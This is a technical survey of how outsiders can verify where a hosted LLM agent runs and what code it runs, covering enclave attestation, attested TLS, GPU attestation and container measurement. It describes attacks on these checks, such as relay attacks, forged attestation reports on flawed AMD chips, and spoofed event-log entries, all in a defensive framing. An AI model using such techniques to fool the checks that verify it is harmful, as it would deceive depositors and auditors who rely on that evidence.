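# Proving where an LLM agent runs and what code it runs: enclaves, container attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

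## What has to be proved about a hosted agent

An LLM agent is a program that calls a large language model in a loop and acts on the answers through tools, for instance by searching the web, sending email or placing orders. Whoever controls the machine it runs on is the agent's host, and this is usually someone other than the people who rely on the agent. These outsiders see only what the host sends them, so researchers in security and cryptography have proposed several ways for a host to prove what it is running. These methods use regions of a processor that the host cannot look into, hashes that tie a running program to its published source code, co-signed records of web traffic, and zero-knowledge proofs.

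In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) built VeriTrade, a trading agent that attaches a proof to each trade. It fetches prices and prediction-market data, prompts Claude Haiku 4.5 (an Anthropic model) for a decision, and trades on a decentralised exchange. If someone puts their savings into a similar agent without the proofs, running on a stranger's server, the stranger can switch the program to a cheaper model, add a line to the prompt that favours some token, feed in a false price, or ignore the program and type the order by hand. In each case, an order arrives from the right account and looks like the agent's decision. An agent that gives advice has the same weakness, because whoever runs the server can type its replies by hand.

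The stranger may be the agent's own developer or the cloud company that rents out the server. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) points out that a cloud operator who controls the hypervisor, the software layer that runs customers' virtual machines, can read an agent's context in plain text. The operator can also change what the agent's tools send back. Someone with a personal assistant could in principle run it at home. That doesn't solve the problem for an agent that manages a shared fund or settles a dispute, because whichever participant ran the server would become the host the others have to trust.

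### Cases of steering and impersonation

The best-documented case is Truth Terminal, a bot that the researcher Andy Ayrey ran on X in 2024. *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) presents it as a chatbot that produces its posts autonomously. Andreessen had given the bot $50,000 in Bitcoin, and an anonymous developer then launched a token, GOAT, which reached a valuation of $300 million. But in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey told Agnew that he chose which of the model's continuations to pursue: "I select branches on this, find the salient parts and create completions."

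That isn't evidence of deceit, and Ayrey was open about it. But Nous Research points out in *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* that a developer who has the password to a bot's account can post or delete messages there without outsiders being able to detect it. Arkham reported in *Did Someone Bot an AI Bot?* (2024) that a trader bought $7,500 of a token called RUSSELL two minutes before Truth Terminal posted about a dog of that name. The trader made about $20,000. Perhaps someone had seen the post in advance, but outsiders had no way to find out.

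A criminal case gives an idea of how far substitution might go. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced fraud charges against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). The app was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any retailer's website. According to the indictment, its real automation rate was "effectively zero percent", and hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre entered the orders. These are allegations, and the company was founded in 2018, well before today's LLM agents. Investors put in more than $40 million, while prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to the internal dashboard whose figures would have exposed the substitution.

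Grigor and colleagues mention further incidents, including one in which a developer supposedly wrote messages as a bot called raiba. They cite posts on X for these, so I give these reports much less weight than Ayrey's own account.

Every agent has a person behind it who wrote its instructions. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only that opened in January 2026, operators set what their agents believe, how they communicate and which topics they take up. *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares the result to a programmable persona. A proof about such an agent would let outsiders check that the operator's influence went through the declared configuration and that nobody overrode it afterwards. The proof would not remove that influence, which is not a problem in itself.

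### Code, model, place and output

A sceptical user of the trading agent could want to know several things, and evidence for one of them is rarely evidence for another.

Most people would first want proof of what code the agent runs. The developer publishes a program and claims that the server loaded exactly this program, with this prompt and these tools. Since the developer may also be the host, the claim needs backing from something the host does not control. Enclave-based systems use a signature from the processor. Depositors need this assurance before they send money, and other agents need it before they hand over a password or a customer's file.

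Knowing an agent's code does not establish which model answers, because many agents contain no model. They send a prompt to an outside service and get text back, and only the company that runs the model can vouch for what produced the text. For example, members of Nous Research and the Teleport/Flashbots team released an agent on X called TEE_HEE, whose loop, memory and accounts ran inside an enclave. For the model, they openly relied on OpenRouter, an outside service, to execute their queries faithfully. When the host runs the model itself, the claim about which model is running is the host's own. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's training and test results, gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one on the card. Customers who pay for a strong model need that proof, as does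 anybody who tested one model and does not want it replaced with another.

If the host might physically attack the chip, or a contract requires data to stay in one country, a verifier also needs proof of which machine runs the agent and where it is. A chip maker can certify that a processor is genuine, but only someone such as the data centre's operator knows where it was installed. *Confidential Computing Proofs* (Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues) therefore describes verifiers who accept a processor only if it is on a list of those installed by a trusted data centre.

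Even if all of this checks out, the host can still start the honest program in an enclave, show everyone the valid evidence, and answer customers from another computer. Anyone who relies on a particular reply, whether the other side of a trade or an auditor a year later, therefore needs a link between that reply and the program. The link has to come from inside the program. The program can have the hardware sign the reply together with the measurement (the hash of the code and configuration loaded into the enclave), or it can sign the reply with a key that exists only inside the enclave. TEE_HEE's program did something similar for an X account. It took over the account, changed the password, and only then requested a signed report containing the account's name.

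### Whom the proof has to withstand

Grigor and colleagues, who develop a formal framework for combining proofs of an agent's parts, assume a fully malicious host. It can replace models, tamper with inputs, invent outputs, and selectively withhold them. They also assume that the host cannot break standard cryptography or corrupt the outside services on which the agent depends. That second assumption is a large one, since a model provider who colluded with the host could send false answers and every proof would still verify.

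The verifier, meaning whoever checks the proof, is not fully trusted either. The standard term is "honest but curious", which means the verifier follows the protocol but will learn whatever it can from what it receives. The host therefore can't publish a complete log of everything the agent sent and received, since the agent's prompts may be trade secrets and its API keys (the strings that give it access to paid services) are worth money to anyone who copies them. A good proof has to meet three conditions: the host can't get a false output accepted, an honest run always passes, and the verifier learns no more than the check requires.

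Nothing in this model guarantees that outputs arrive. The host can cut the power, and the builders of TEE_HEE said they could shut down the only machine that ran it. Control over which outputs arrive also leaves room for manipulation. Language models usually answer with some randomness, so a host could run the trading agent twenty times on the same morning's prices. If eighteen runs end in "hold" and two in "buy" for a token the host owns, the host can forward one "buy" with a valid proof and discard the rest. The host may also see an order before anyone else does and trade ahead of it, or present yesterday's decision as today's. Grigor and colleagues suggest cryptographic timestamps or public random values to guard against such replays. They do not claim to have solved the problem of a host choosing among outputs. Their proofs authenticate outputs, and they leave freedom from the host's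 influence as a goal for later work.

Forough and colleagues divide the field more finely, into nine security goals. Some are to keep the user's inputs, the model and its prompts, and the agent's memory secret, and to prevent leaks through timing and other side channels. The others are to ensure that the intended code runs, that nobody alters tool calls, that messages come from their claimed senders, that a result's origins can be traced, and that evidence is fresh. They add that this list is narrower than agent safety. For example, an agent that meets all nine goals can still make a bad trade.

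### The basic tools

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, and for a good one, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the word "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. A developer can therefore publish a program's 64-character SHA-256 hash, and anyone who later obtains a copy of the program can check that every byte matches. The hash does not show who wrote the program or whether any machine is running it.

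*Digital signatures* identify who signed a message. The signer keeps a private key and gives out a matching public key. She signs the message "sell 10 shares" with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those words. If the host changes 10 to 100, the check fails.

The verifier also needs to know whose key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain key belongs to a certain owner, and certificates can form a *chain*. For an Intel enclave, Intel uses its root key to certify a key tied to one particular processor, sometimes through keys in between. The processor's key signs the attestation report, the document that contains the enclave's measurement. A verifier who has never heard of this processor needs only Intel's root public key to check the signatures from there to the report.

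An *enclave* is a hardware-isolated region, anything from a single process to a whole virtual machine, whose contents the rest of the computer cannot read or alter. Russinovich and colleagues give the example of Alice, who wants to rent Bob's sailboat. Bob requires a renter who is at least 30, has a sailing licence, can pay, and has insurance or the means to do without it. Alice meets the conditions but does not want to show him her papers, so they write his rules into a program that she can inspect and run it in an enclave. Alice enters her documents, and if they pass, the enclave issues a signed report that Bob can check. The report covers the program and the rules, which the hardware measured before any documents went in, so it contains nothing about Alice's bank balance.

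A *zero-knowledge proof* can do the same with mathematics instead of special hardware. In another example from Russinovich and colleagues, the owner of a private database publishes its hash. When someone sends a query, the owner returns the result with a proof that the hidden database has the published hash and that running the query on it gives this result. The verifier sees no other entry. An agent's host might treat a secret prompt in the same way.

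A zero-knowledge proof depends on mathematical assumptions and correct software, whereas an attestation report also depends on the chip's design, manufacture and handling. If a cosmic ray flips a bit undetected during the computation, the enclave may sign a wrong result, while the zero-knowledge proof will fail to verify. But the enclave runs at nearly the processor's normal speed, and producing a zero-knowledge proof takes several orders of magnitude more computation than running the program itself.

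### Why an agent card or an access token is not enough

The credentials that agents already carry do not prove what code is running. Under Agent2Agent, a Google protocol through which agents find and address one another, each agent has a "card" that describes its capabilities, and its publisher can sign the card. Otsuka and colleagues find that the signature shows only that nobody has altered the card since the publisher signed it. A host can sign a card that describes one program and run another, and the signature will still be valid. Code signing has the same limit, because it ties a file to its publisher before the file runs and does not show what happens afterwards.

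An access token is even weaker evidence of which program is running. Under OAuth 2.0, the standard for letting an application act on someone's account, the token represents permission from a person or an organisation. The agent can present it, but so can a script or an employee who has copied it. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared API keys, which do not distinguish one agent from another. Workload certificates, which a company's infrastructure issues to a running process after checking its properties, are stronger evidence. They authenticate the container (the package in which a program runs) but do not guarantee what the process will do next.

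On Moltbook, a site for AI agents only, an account did not prove that an agent was posting. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that anyone with an API key could post as any registered agent, and security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. Li tried to tell people from programs by the timing of their posts. Moltbook's agents normally wake on a fixed schedule, every four hours or more, so Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average, and counted a value below 0.5 as autonomous and one above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. When the site returned from a 44-hour shutdown that had reset all credentials, accounts with irregular timing came back first, which fits Li's reading. But timing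 is circumstantial evidence, because an agent that wakes whenever the price of Bitcoin jumps would look human by this measure, and a person who posts by hand every four hours would look autonomous.

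## How an enclave proves what code it loaded

Through remote attestation, a verifier anywhere can obtain and check an enclave's signed report. This gives far more direct evidence about an agent than the timing of its posts does.

### The protocol step by step

Suppose a fund's trading agent runs in an enclave on a rented server, and a depositor wants to check it from her laptop before she sends money. The exchange goes like this:

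1. The host loads the agent's code into the enclave, and the hardware hashes it on the way in. The resulting hash is the measurement, *m*.
2. The depositor's laptop sends a fresh random number, *n* (cryptographers call it a nonce).
3. The program in the enclave requests a report. It hands over a short piece of data of its own, up to 64 bytes on Intel and AMD chips, which covers *n*.
4. The hardware puts *m*, the program's data, the firmware's patch level and some settings into the report. It signs the report with a key that neither the host nor the program is supposed to be able to read.
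5. The laptop checks the signature and the certificates behind it, the patch level, *m* and *n*.

The certificate check rules out a report that the host forged or produced on an imitation chip. The laptop also checks the patch level, because a genuine chip can still run firmware with a known vulnerability. Comparing *m* with the expected value reveals whether the enclave loaded a different program. It catches even a one-line change to a prompt, if the hardware included the prompt in the hash. The random number prevents the host from reusing an old report.

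The laptop compares *m* with a list of approved measurements. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, points out that the evidence is only as good as this list. If the list is out of date, the laptop may accept a version of the agent with known bugs. Tracing a measurement back to readable source code is a separate problem.

Step 1 also affects when secrets can be loaded. *EXIA*, by Huang, Kao and colleagues, describes how a virtual machine starts under AMD SEV-SNP, one of the main enclave technologies. The machine begins as an unencrypted image, so the image can't contain passwords or API keys. AMD's security processor hashes the content and layout of the machine's memory pages, and the owner sends in the secrets only after checking the hash.

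The measurement describes the program at launch. If the host later exploits a memory bug in the program by sending a malformed message, *m* stays the same and the report still verifies. Huang and colleagues propose a second, running hash that covers every input the program receives, in order. The user computes the same hash from the queries she sent, and a mismatch shows that the host inserted other input. Their current version works only where the verifier knows all the inputs, so it suits a training run on a public dataset much better than an agent that reads web pages. The depositor has no copy of what the agent read.

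### Binding an answer to the program

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use a simple scheme to tie the answer on the depositor's screen to the program. A public program *f* takes an input *x* and a secret *s* and returns

*r* = *f*(*x*, *s*).

Before it releases *r*, the program computes

*d* = Hash(*x*, *r*)

and puts *d* in the report as its own data. The user already has the question *x* and the answer *r*, so she can compute the hash herself and compare. In their system, *f* contains a guardrail, which is a filter that checks what an agent does and writes, and *s* is the developer's private agent. The user never sees *s*, and the measurement does not cover it.

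On its own, *d* proves very little, because the hardware signs whatever data the program gives it. A dishonest program could hash an answer that somebody typed by hand and get a valid signature on the hash. The user can rely on *d* only because the signature makes *m* credible, *m* identifies *f*, and anyone can read in *f*'s published code that it fills the field with the hash of an answer it has just produced.

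Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, and then tampered with each part. When they changed a line of the guardrail's code, the measurement no longer matched (10 out of 10 attempts). When they changed a byte of the report, the signature check failed (100 out of 100), and when they changed the answer, the hash of *x* and *r* no longer matched (100 out of 100). These results show that the software performs its checks correctly, but they are little evidence that it would stop a skilled attacker, who would attack the hardware or look for a bug in *f*.

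With the formula alone, a host can still pass off an old answer as new. If the depositor asks the same question in March and October, the host can reuse the March answer in October, because it still matches the March report. Including the random number in the hash, so that *d* = Hash(*n*, *x*, *r*), prevents this.

Bicakci applies the same idea to a public agency that scores grant proposals with a language model. For each proposal, the enclave signs a bundle containing hashes of the submitted file and of the cleaned-up text given to the model, measurements of the model and the scoring rubric, a timestamp and the result. An applicant can hash her own PDF and check it against the signed hash. But the software that cleans up the text runs outside the enclave, so the hardware's signature doesn't cover that step. An auditor who suspects that the software dropped a paragraph would have to repeat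 the cleaning.

### Why the report needs the connection key

The host can mount a relay attack by running the honest agent in an enclave on machine A and his own program on machine B. The depositor's laptop connects to B and sends its random number. B passes the number to A, receives a genuine report with the right *m* and *n*, and returns it to the laptop. Every check in step 5 passes, so the depositor sends her password to B.

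To prevent it, the program in the enclave creates a key pair for the connection and includes a hash of the public key in the report. The laptop then checks that the machine at the other end holds the matching private key. B fails this check because the private key never left A. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, already uses such keys, and engineers call the combination of TLS and attestation attested TLS.

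When the report contains the key, answers that arrive over the connection don't need their own reports. The depositor knows they came from the enclave, but she can't prove it to anyone else, because both ends of a TLS connection hold the same encryption keys and she could have made up the transcript. An auditor a year later would still need a report that contains *d*.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) found that this defence is weaker than the makers of many products assumed. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, they examined seven ways of tying a report to a connection during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. Each used the client's random numbers, the server's public key, an early secret from the handshake, or some combination of them. An automated protocol checker found a relay attack against all seven.

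To carry out the attack, an attacker must first extract the connection's private key from the enclave, through physical access or leaks from the processor, according to *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. The attacker can then use the key on another machine and present the enclave's report there, because nothing in the report depends on the connection itself. The entry covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a system for running AI in enclaves, and listed no patch when it appeared in March. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* also names Edgeless Systems' Contrast and the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

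Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues found the flaw, and their document is a working draft that no standards body has adopted. Still, the evidence for the flaw is strong. Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems and Privasys, another maker of enclave software, have all published advisories, and a proposed standard with the same weakness was withdrawn in July. It is much less clear how often a real attacker could get the key.

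The remedy is to finish the handshake first and attest afterwards. Slides by Sardar (2026) for a standards meeting in March give the order: the client sends a request over the finished connection, the server replies with an authenticator that includes the report, and the client validates both. By then the two ends share a secret unique to their connection, and the report can cover a value derived from it. A relay needs separate connections to the client and the enclave, and these have different secrets, so the enclave's report contains the wrong value for the client. Privasys moved to this design on 4 September 2026.

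Two other proposals, both from 2026, tackle the problem differently. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* attests that the server's contribution to the current connection's secret came from inside the protected machine, and keeps the usual certificate check. *PRA-TLS* tests whether two enclave programs are on the same machine. One encrypts the verifier's random number with a key that only enclaves on that machine can derive, and the other has to decrypt it. Decryption fails if someone has relayed the request to a different machine.

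Even a perfect link between report and connection doesn't establish which server is at the other end, because every enclave that runs the same public program has the same *m*. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found that when attested TLS protocols replace the server's ordinary certificate with a report, an attacker can divert a connection to any enclave anywhere that runs the same software. One broken enclave could then endanger the users of all the others. The obvious response is to require both the certificate and the report.

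### Five platforms compared

The protocol is much the same everywhere, but the hardware differs in what it isolates, what it hashes and who stands behind the signature.

| Platform | What it isolates | What it measures | Whose key signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of a single process | The enclave's initial code, data and memory layout | Intel's quoting enclave on the same machine, with a key that chains to Intel |
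| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | The initial image, plus hashes that software adds while starting up | A quoting enclave, as with SGX |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | The content and layout of the initial memory pages | AMD's security processor, with a key that AMD certifies for the chip or for the cloud provider |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine split off from a customer's larger one, with no disk or network connection of its own | The enclave's image, with further hashes for the kernel and the application | Amazon |
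| Arm CCA | A whole virtual machine, or "realm" | The realm's initial contents, plus hashes that software adds later, and separately the platform's firmware | One key for the realm and one for the platform, with a chain to the platform's maker |

SGX has the smallest trusted computing base, meaning the hardware and software that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. But an agent usually comes with a language runtime, many libraries and perhaps a browser, and putting all of that into a virtual machine is far easier than cutting it down for SGX. The trusted computing base then includes the guest operating system, so a bug in its kernel can undo the guarantee just as a bug in the agent can.

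The last column matters most to the depositor. On Nitro, Amazon supplies the isolation, measures the code and signs the result. Jin and colleagues openly accept this, and it makes sense in their setting, where the suspect is the agent's developer and Amazon is an outsider. The attestation would be useless against Amazon. With Intel and AMD, the company that signs normally doesn't run the server.

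How hard a report is to forge also depends on where the signing key is stored. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that SGX and TDX keep the key in main memory, so someone who can attach a device to the memory modules may extract it and forge reports. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, forged TDX reports in another way, using a device that drops writes to memory.

Formal analysis has also found problems in TDX. *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms* (Sardar) models the platform's initialisation, which earlier work had left out. With that step included, integrity, freshness and secrecy all failed under Intel's own definition of which components must be trusted.

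Arm CCA is still mostly a design. Sakurai found no production hardware in September 2026 and had to test on an emulator.

### Attesting a GPU

If the host runs the language model itself, most of the computation runs on a graphics processor (GPU), outside the CPU's enclave. Forough and colleagues note that an ordinary CPU enclave can send work to a GPU but can't protect the data in the GPU's memory. The H100 was Nvidia's first GPU with a confidential mode, in which the chip blocks the host from accessing the protected part of the GPU's memory.

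The confidential VM verifies the GPU in a separate attestation. When the VM starts, its driver performs a key exchange with the GPU, which identifies itself with a key Nvidia built into the chip and certified. From then on, the two encrypt what they send each other, because the host controls the wires and buffers between them. The VM sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report with measurements of its firmware and settings. Software in the VM checks the certificates and whether Nvidia has revoked any of them, then compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes. The VM should load the model's weights onto the GPU only after these checks pass.

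The depositor usually has no direct contact with the GPU. She reads a report from the CPU, which contains the VM's measurement. That measurement covers the code that checks the GPU, and this code stops if the check fails, so she infers that the GPU passed. A cautious verifier can ask for both the CPU and GPU reports and check them herself.

Valid reports from the CPU and the GPU don't prove that the two chips work together, even if both contain the depositor's random number. The host could have fetched the GPU's report from a card in another rack and be running the model on an unprotected one. The key exchange between the driver and the GPU links the two chips, so the depositor depends on the measured code to have performed it. The GPU's measurements cover its firmware but not the model, so to show which weights were loaded, the VM has to hash them and include the hash in its own evidence.

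### Flaws, patch levels and revoked keys

All of this depends on the chip enforcing the isolation its vendor advertises. In 2026, researchers published several software-only attacks on AMD SEV-SNP, and two of them show clearly what goes wrong for a verifier.

Fabricked, which a team at ETH Zurich disclosed in April, is the more alarming attack. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that a malicious host could read and change a confidential VM's memory with a 100% success rate and without touching the hardware. The host could also forge attestation reports, so that a malicious image passed as a trusted one. In another demonstration, the researchers switched debugging on after the depositor had accepted a report stating that it was off, which let the host decrypt the VM's memory.

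StackWarp, a hardware flaw in AMD processors made public in January 2026, let a host run its own code inside a confidential VM, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). The researchers who found it could recover a private key from one faulty signature. AMD had issued updates in July and October 2025, and one of the researchers advised operators with high integrity requirements to consider temporarily turning off hyperthreading (running two streams of instructions on one core).

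The official severity scores understate the risk here. StackWarp got 4.6 out of 10 and Fabricked 5.9, both "medium". AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* explains that the StackWarp attacker needs administrator privileges on the server. Those are usually hard for an attacker to get, but an agent's host, whom the enclave is meant to keep out, has them from the start.

A firmware update repairs such a flaw only on machines whose owners install it, and a dishonest host has every reason not to. This is why reports contain the patch level. For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the minimum that a verifier should demand: 0x5 on the current EPYC 9005 series, with firmware from 26 November 2025, and 0x1C on an older line. (The numbers are hexadecimal, and each product line has its own count.)

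A host that can forge reports could write a higher patch level into them, so AMD ties the patch level to the signing key. The chip derives the key from an internal secret and the patch level, and old firmware can't compute the key for newer firmware. AMD's certificate for each key states the patch level. Anyone who gets the internal secret can sign reports for any patch level. Researchers have obtained it, again with software alone, from EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, so on an affected Milan chip the patch level no longer proves that anyone installed the update.

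If a key is stolen, the chip maker revokes it by adding its certificate to a signed list. Verifiers need a current copy of this list to reject reports from revoked keys. Sakurai points out that somebody first has to report the theft to the vendor, and that the vendor may take a while to act, so he suggests that organisations keep lists for their own machines.

Verifiers are also exposed before a flaw becomes public. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) told AMD about another break of SEV-SNP on 26 September 2025 and published it in *BreakFAST* on 12 May 2026. For more than seven months, an outside verifier could not know which patch level to require. Such delays are standard practice and probably protect more people than they harm, but an attestation report that passed every check during that time was weaker evidence than it seemed.

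### One report, field by field

Suppose the fund's agent runs on an AMD EPYC 9005 server. The depositor's program opens a connection, sends a random number and asks what the agent plans to do with her deposit. The program receives an answer and a report. The values below are invented, except the minimum patch level, which comes from AMD.

| Field | What the program requires | What it finds | Result |
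|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | A valid chain to AMD's root key, with nothing revoked | Valid chain, not on the current list | Pass |
| Patch level | At least 0x5 | 0x4 | **Fail** |
| Debugging | Off | Off | Pass |
| Hyperthreading | Off | Off | Pass |
| Measurement | 7be1…, the value for the published agent | 7be1… | Pass |
| Program's data | A hash of the random number, this connection's secret value, the question and the answer | The same hash | Pass |

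The program rejects the report and sends no money because one check failed. The other five passed, but a host with firmware 0x4 could use Fabricked to make a malicious image produce exactly this measurement. Even if debugging is off now, it might be on a minute later.

The host installs the update and restarts the server. The depositor's program connects again with a new random number, and the new report shows 0x5. A different key signed this report, because the key depends on the patch level, and AMD's certificate for that key confirms 0x5. Every other field passes, so the program accepts the report.

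The check in the last row fails if the host edits the answer on its way out, sends an old report, or relays one from another connection. If he adds a line to the prompt inside the measured image, the measurement changes.

The program must perform the comparison in the last row, and not every program has. In August 2026 Cocos AI disclosed in a critical advisory that on AMD machines its client could accept a report in which the program's data was empty or missing. Such a report would have a genuine signature but nothing tying it to the connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues list the advisory among their findings.

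## Container attestation: from source code to the running agent

The hardware measures a confidential virtual machine (VM) before the agent is loaded. On Intel TDX, the first measurement covers only the firmware that starts the VM. The firmware loads an operating system, which then downloads the agent as one or more container images (packaged programs with their dependencies). Two funds with different agents can therefore have the same first measurement, and a depositor who checks only that value cannot tell which agent will handle her money.

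A developer could build the agent into the operating system image, so that the early measurements cover both. But then every change to a prompt produces a new system image, and somebody has to review the whole of it again. With containers, reviewers can examine the operating system once and afterwards read only the agent's code. In exchange, the depositor has a longer chain to follow:

1. The developer publishes the source code.
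2. A build turns the code into a container image, and the image's hash is its digest.
3. A configuration file lists the images to run, with their startup arguments and environment variables (named settings that a program reads when it starts).
4. The operating system in the VM hashes this file and adds the hash to a runtime register.
5. The hardware signs a report that contains the register's value.

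The verifier checks the chain backwards, from the signature to the register, then to the file and the digests in it, and finally to the source code. The signature directly supports only the register's value, so every earlier link needs its own evidence.

### Registers that software can only extend

Software in the VM can't overwrite a runtime register. It can only extend it, which means that the hardware joins the new event to the old value and stores the hash of the two:

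new = Hash(old || event)

The sign || joins two strings end to end. Each hash includes the register's old value, so the final value depends on every event and on their order. If the operating system has recorded a malicious agent, nobody can reset the register to the value expected for the genuine agent without restarting the VM, because that would require finding an input that hashes to a value chosen in advance.

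TDX has four such registers, each 48 bytes long. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes how the open-source framework of the same name fills them. The framework, from Phala Network, runs ordinary Docker containers in confidential VMs. As the system starts, each component measures the next.

| Register | What it records |
|---|---|
| MRTD (fixed at launch) | The virtual firmware |
| RTMR0 | The virtual hardware, such as processors and memory |
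| RTMR1 | The Linux kernel |
| RTMR2 | The root filesystem, which holds the rest of the operating system |
| RTMR3 | The file that lists the containers, and other events during startup |

Other descriptions divide the early components slightly differently. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) describes the root filesystem's hash as part of the kernel's command line, which RTMR2 covers. A verifier doesn't have to resolve this difference by hand, because a public tool computes the expected values on a machine without TDX.

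RTMR3 identifies the agent, but it is also the easiest register to fake. The operating system writes to it, so a host who boots his own operating system can extend RTMR3 with any events, including the hash of the honest agent's file. The depositor's program therefore has to check MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR2 first. It can trust RTMR3 only if they match an operating system known to record its containers accurately.

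### Replaying an event log

RTMR3 is a single hash, and a verifier can't extract the individual events from it. The VM therefore also sends a log of the events, and the verifier repeats the calculation. Phala's *TEE Meme Coin Community* gives the log of TEE_HEE, the agent on X that Nous Research helped to build. It has three entries:

- *r*₀ = 48 zero bytes
- *r*₁ = SHA-384(*r*₀ || 5ec11fc7…312f0bde), for the root filesystem
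- *r*₂ = SHA-384(*r*₁ || 70ec07c3…93fe2c4b), for the file that lists the containers
- *r*₃ = SHA-384(*r*₂ || ca0d145f…0aff0628), for a certificate

Each event is a 32-byte hash, which the program pads with zeros to 48 bytes. The last step gives 547fcba4…220c113f, which matches the value of RTMR3 in the agent's signed report. If someone had changed one character of the container file, *r*₂ and *r*₃ would both be different. The host can deliver the log without a signature, because altering an entry would make the replay end in the wrong value.

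Logs have since grown longer. Phala's *How to Verify Your Application with MR-CONFIG-ID* (2026) lists ten events, including the hash of the container file, an identifier for the particular VM, and the identity of the service that supplied its keys. One of the ten events records which key server the VM reached, and this can change from one start to the next. A verifier therefore can't calculate the final RTMR3 in advance. She has to replay the log and then compare the individual entries with the values she expects.

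A running application can add its own events to RTMR3, so a malicious agent could append a second entry that looks like the hash of a legitimate container file. A verifier that reads only the last such entry would accept it. *shade-attestation 0.2.0*, a library that checks dstack reports, requires the container-file entry and the key-service entry to appear exactly once each.

Phala also offers a shortcut using another 48-byte field in the report, MR-CONFIG-ID, which can hold the hash of the container file and stays the same at every start. But the host sets this field through QEMU, the program it uses to launch the VM. According to zkSecurity, dstack's operating system hashes the file itself and stops if the result doesn't match the field, so the field is reliable only if the verifier has confirmed that dstack's operating system is running. The complete sample program in Phala's tutorial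 doesn't confirm this. It checks the hardware's signature and the field, then prints "Application identity verified." A host could boot a different operating system, write the expected hash into the field and pass both checks.

### From a digest back to source code

The depositor now has a digest she trusts, but she can't tell what the agent does from 64 hexadecimal characters. There are four main ways to connect the digest to code that someone can read.

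In a *reproducible build*, anyone who repeats the build gets the same bytes. The depositor, or an auditor she trusts, downloads the source code, builds the image and compares digests, so she doesn't have to trust the developer's computer. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) notes that a verifier needs the complete set of build tools, an identical environment, and about as much computing power as the original build used. A single different timestamp in a file changes the digest. Zhou and colleagues consider reproducible builds the gold standard but often impractical for complex applications, and an agent with a browser and a few hundred libraries surely counts as one. They also mention Ken Thompson's attack, in which a compromised compiler inserts a backdoor that is nowhere in the source. Comparing digests won't reveal the backdoor if everyone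 uses the same compromised compiler, because the digests will match.

A *build inside an enclave* spares the verifier the repetition. *Attestable Audit* (2026) writes the procedure down precisely. The enclave hashes the source code *S* and the build configuration *C*, performs the build, and measures the result *B*. It then requests an attestation report whose program data is

*d* = Hash(Hash(*S*), Hash(*C*), measurement of *B*).

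The build report certifies that source code with a given hash, built with a given configuration, produces a program with a given measurement. The source can stay private. An auditor reads it under a confidentiality agreement and publishes its hash, and the depositor checks that the same hash appears in the build report.

The enclave also needs protection from the build, because build scripts can run malicious code. *Kettle* (2026) describes an earlier system in which a protected client records the hash of the source repository before the build starts, then runs the build in a separate sandbox. The build tool itself must also be verifiable. Kettle, which is a tool for attested builds, has reproducible builds, so anyone can rebuild each release and the VM image that contains it. The programs built with Kettle don't have to be reproducible.

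This approach requires trusting the hardware at the moment of the build. An attacker who forged a report on a vulnerable chip could keep using it to make a malicious image appear genuine, even on patched and secure servers. A build can also download a library that the recorded source doesn't pin to a version, in which case the source hash covers the request for the library but not the code that was downloaded.

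*Signed build records* are the easiest for developers. Phala's *Verify your application* recommends Sigstore, a public signing service that ties a container image to the GitHub repository and automated workflow that built it. Lit Protocol's *Full verification* tells users to check such signatures on images from Lit's public repository. A developer can't easily attach this record to an image built on his own laptop, but the verifier has to trust GitHub's build machines. She also has to trust that nobody has taken over the repository, since an attacker who changes the workflow gets a valid signature on whatever it builds. She should read the exact version of the code that the record names, because a valid signature is of little use to her if she hasn't read the code.

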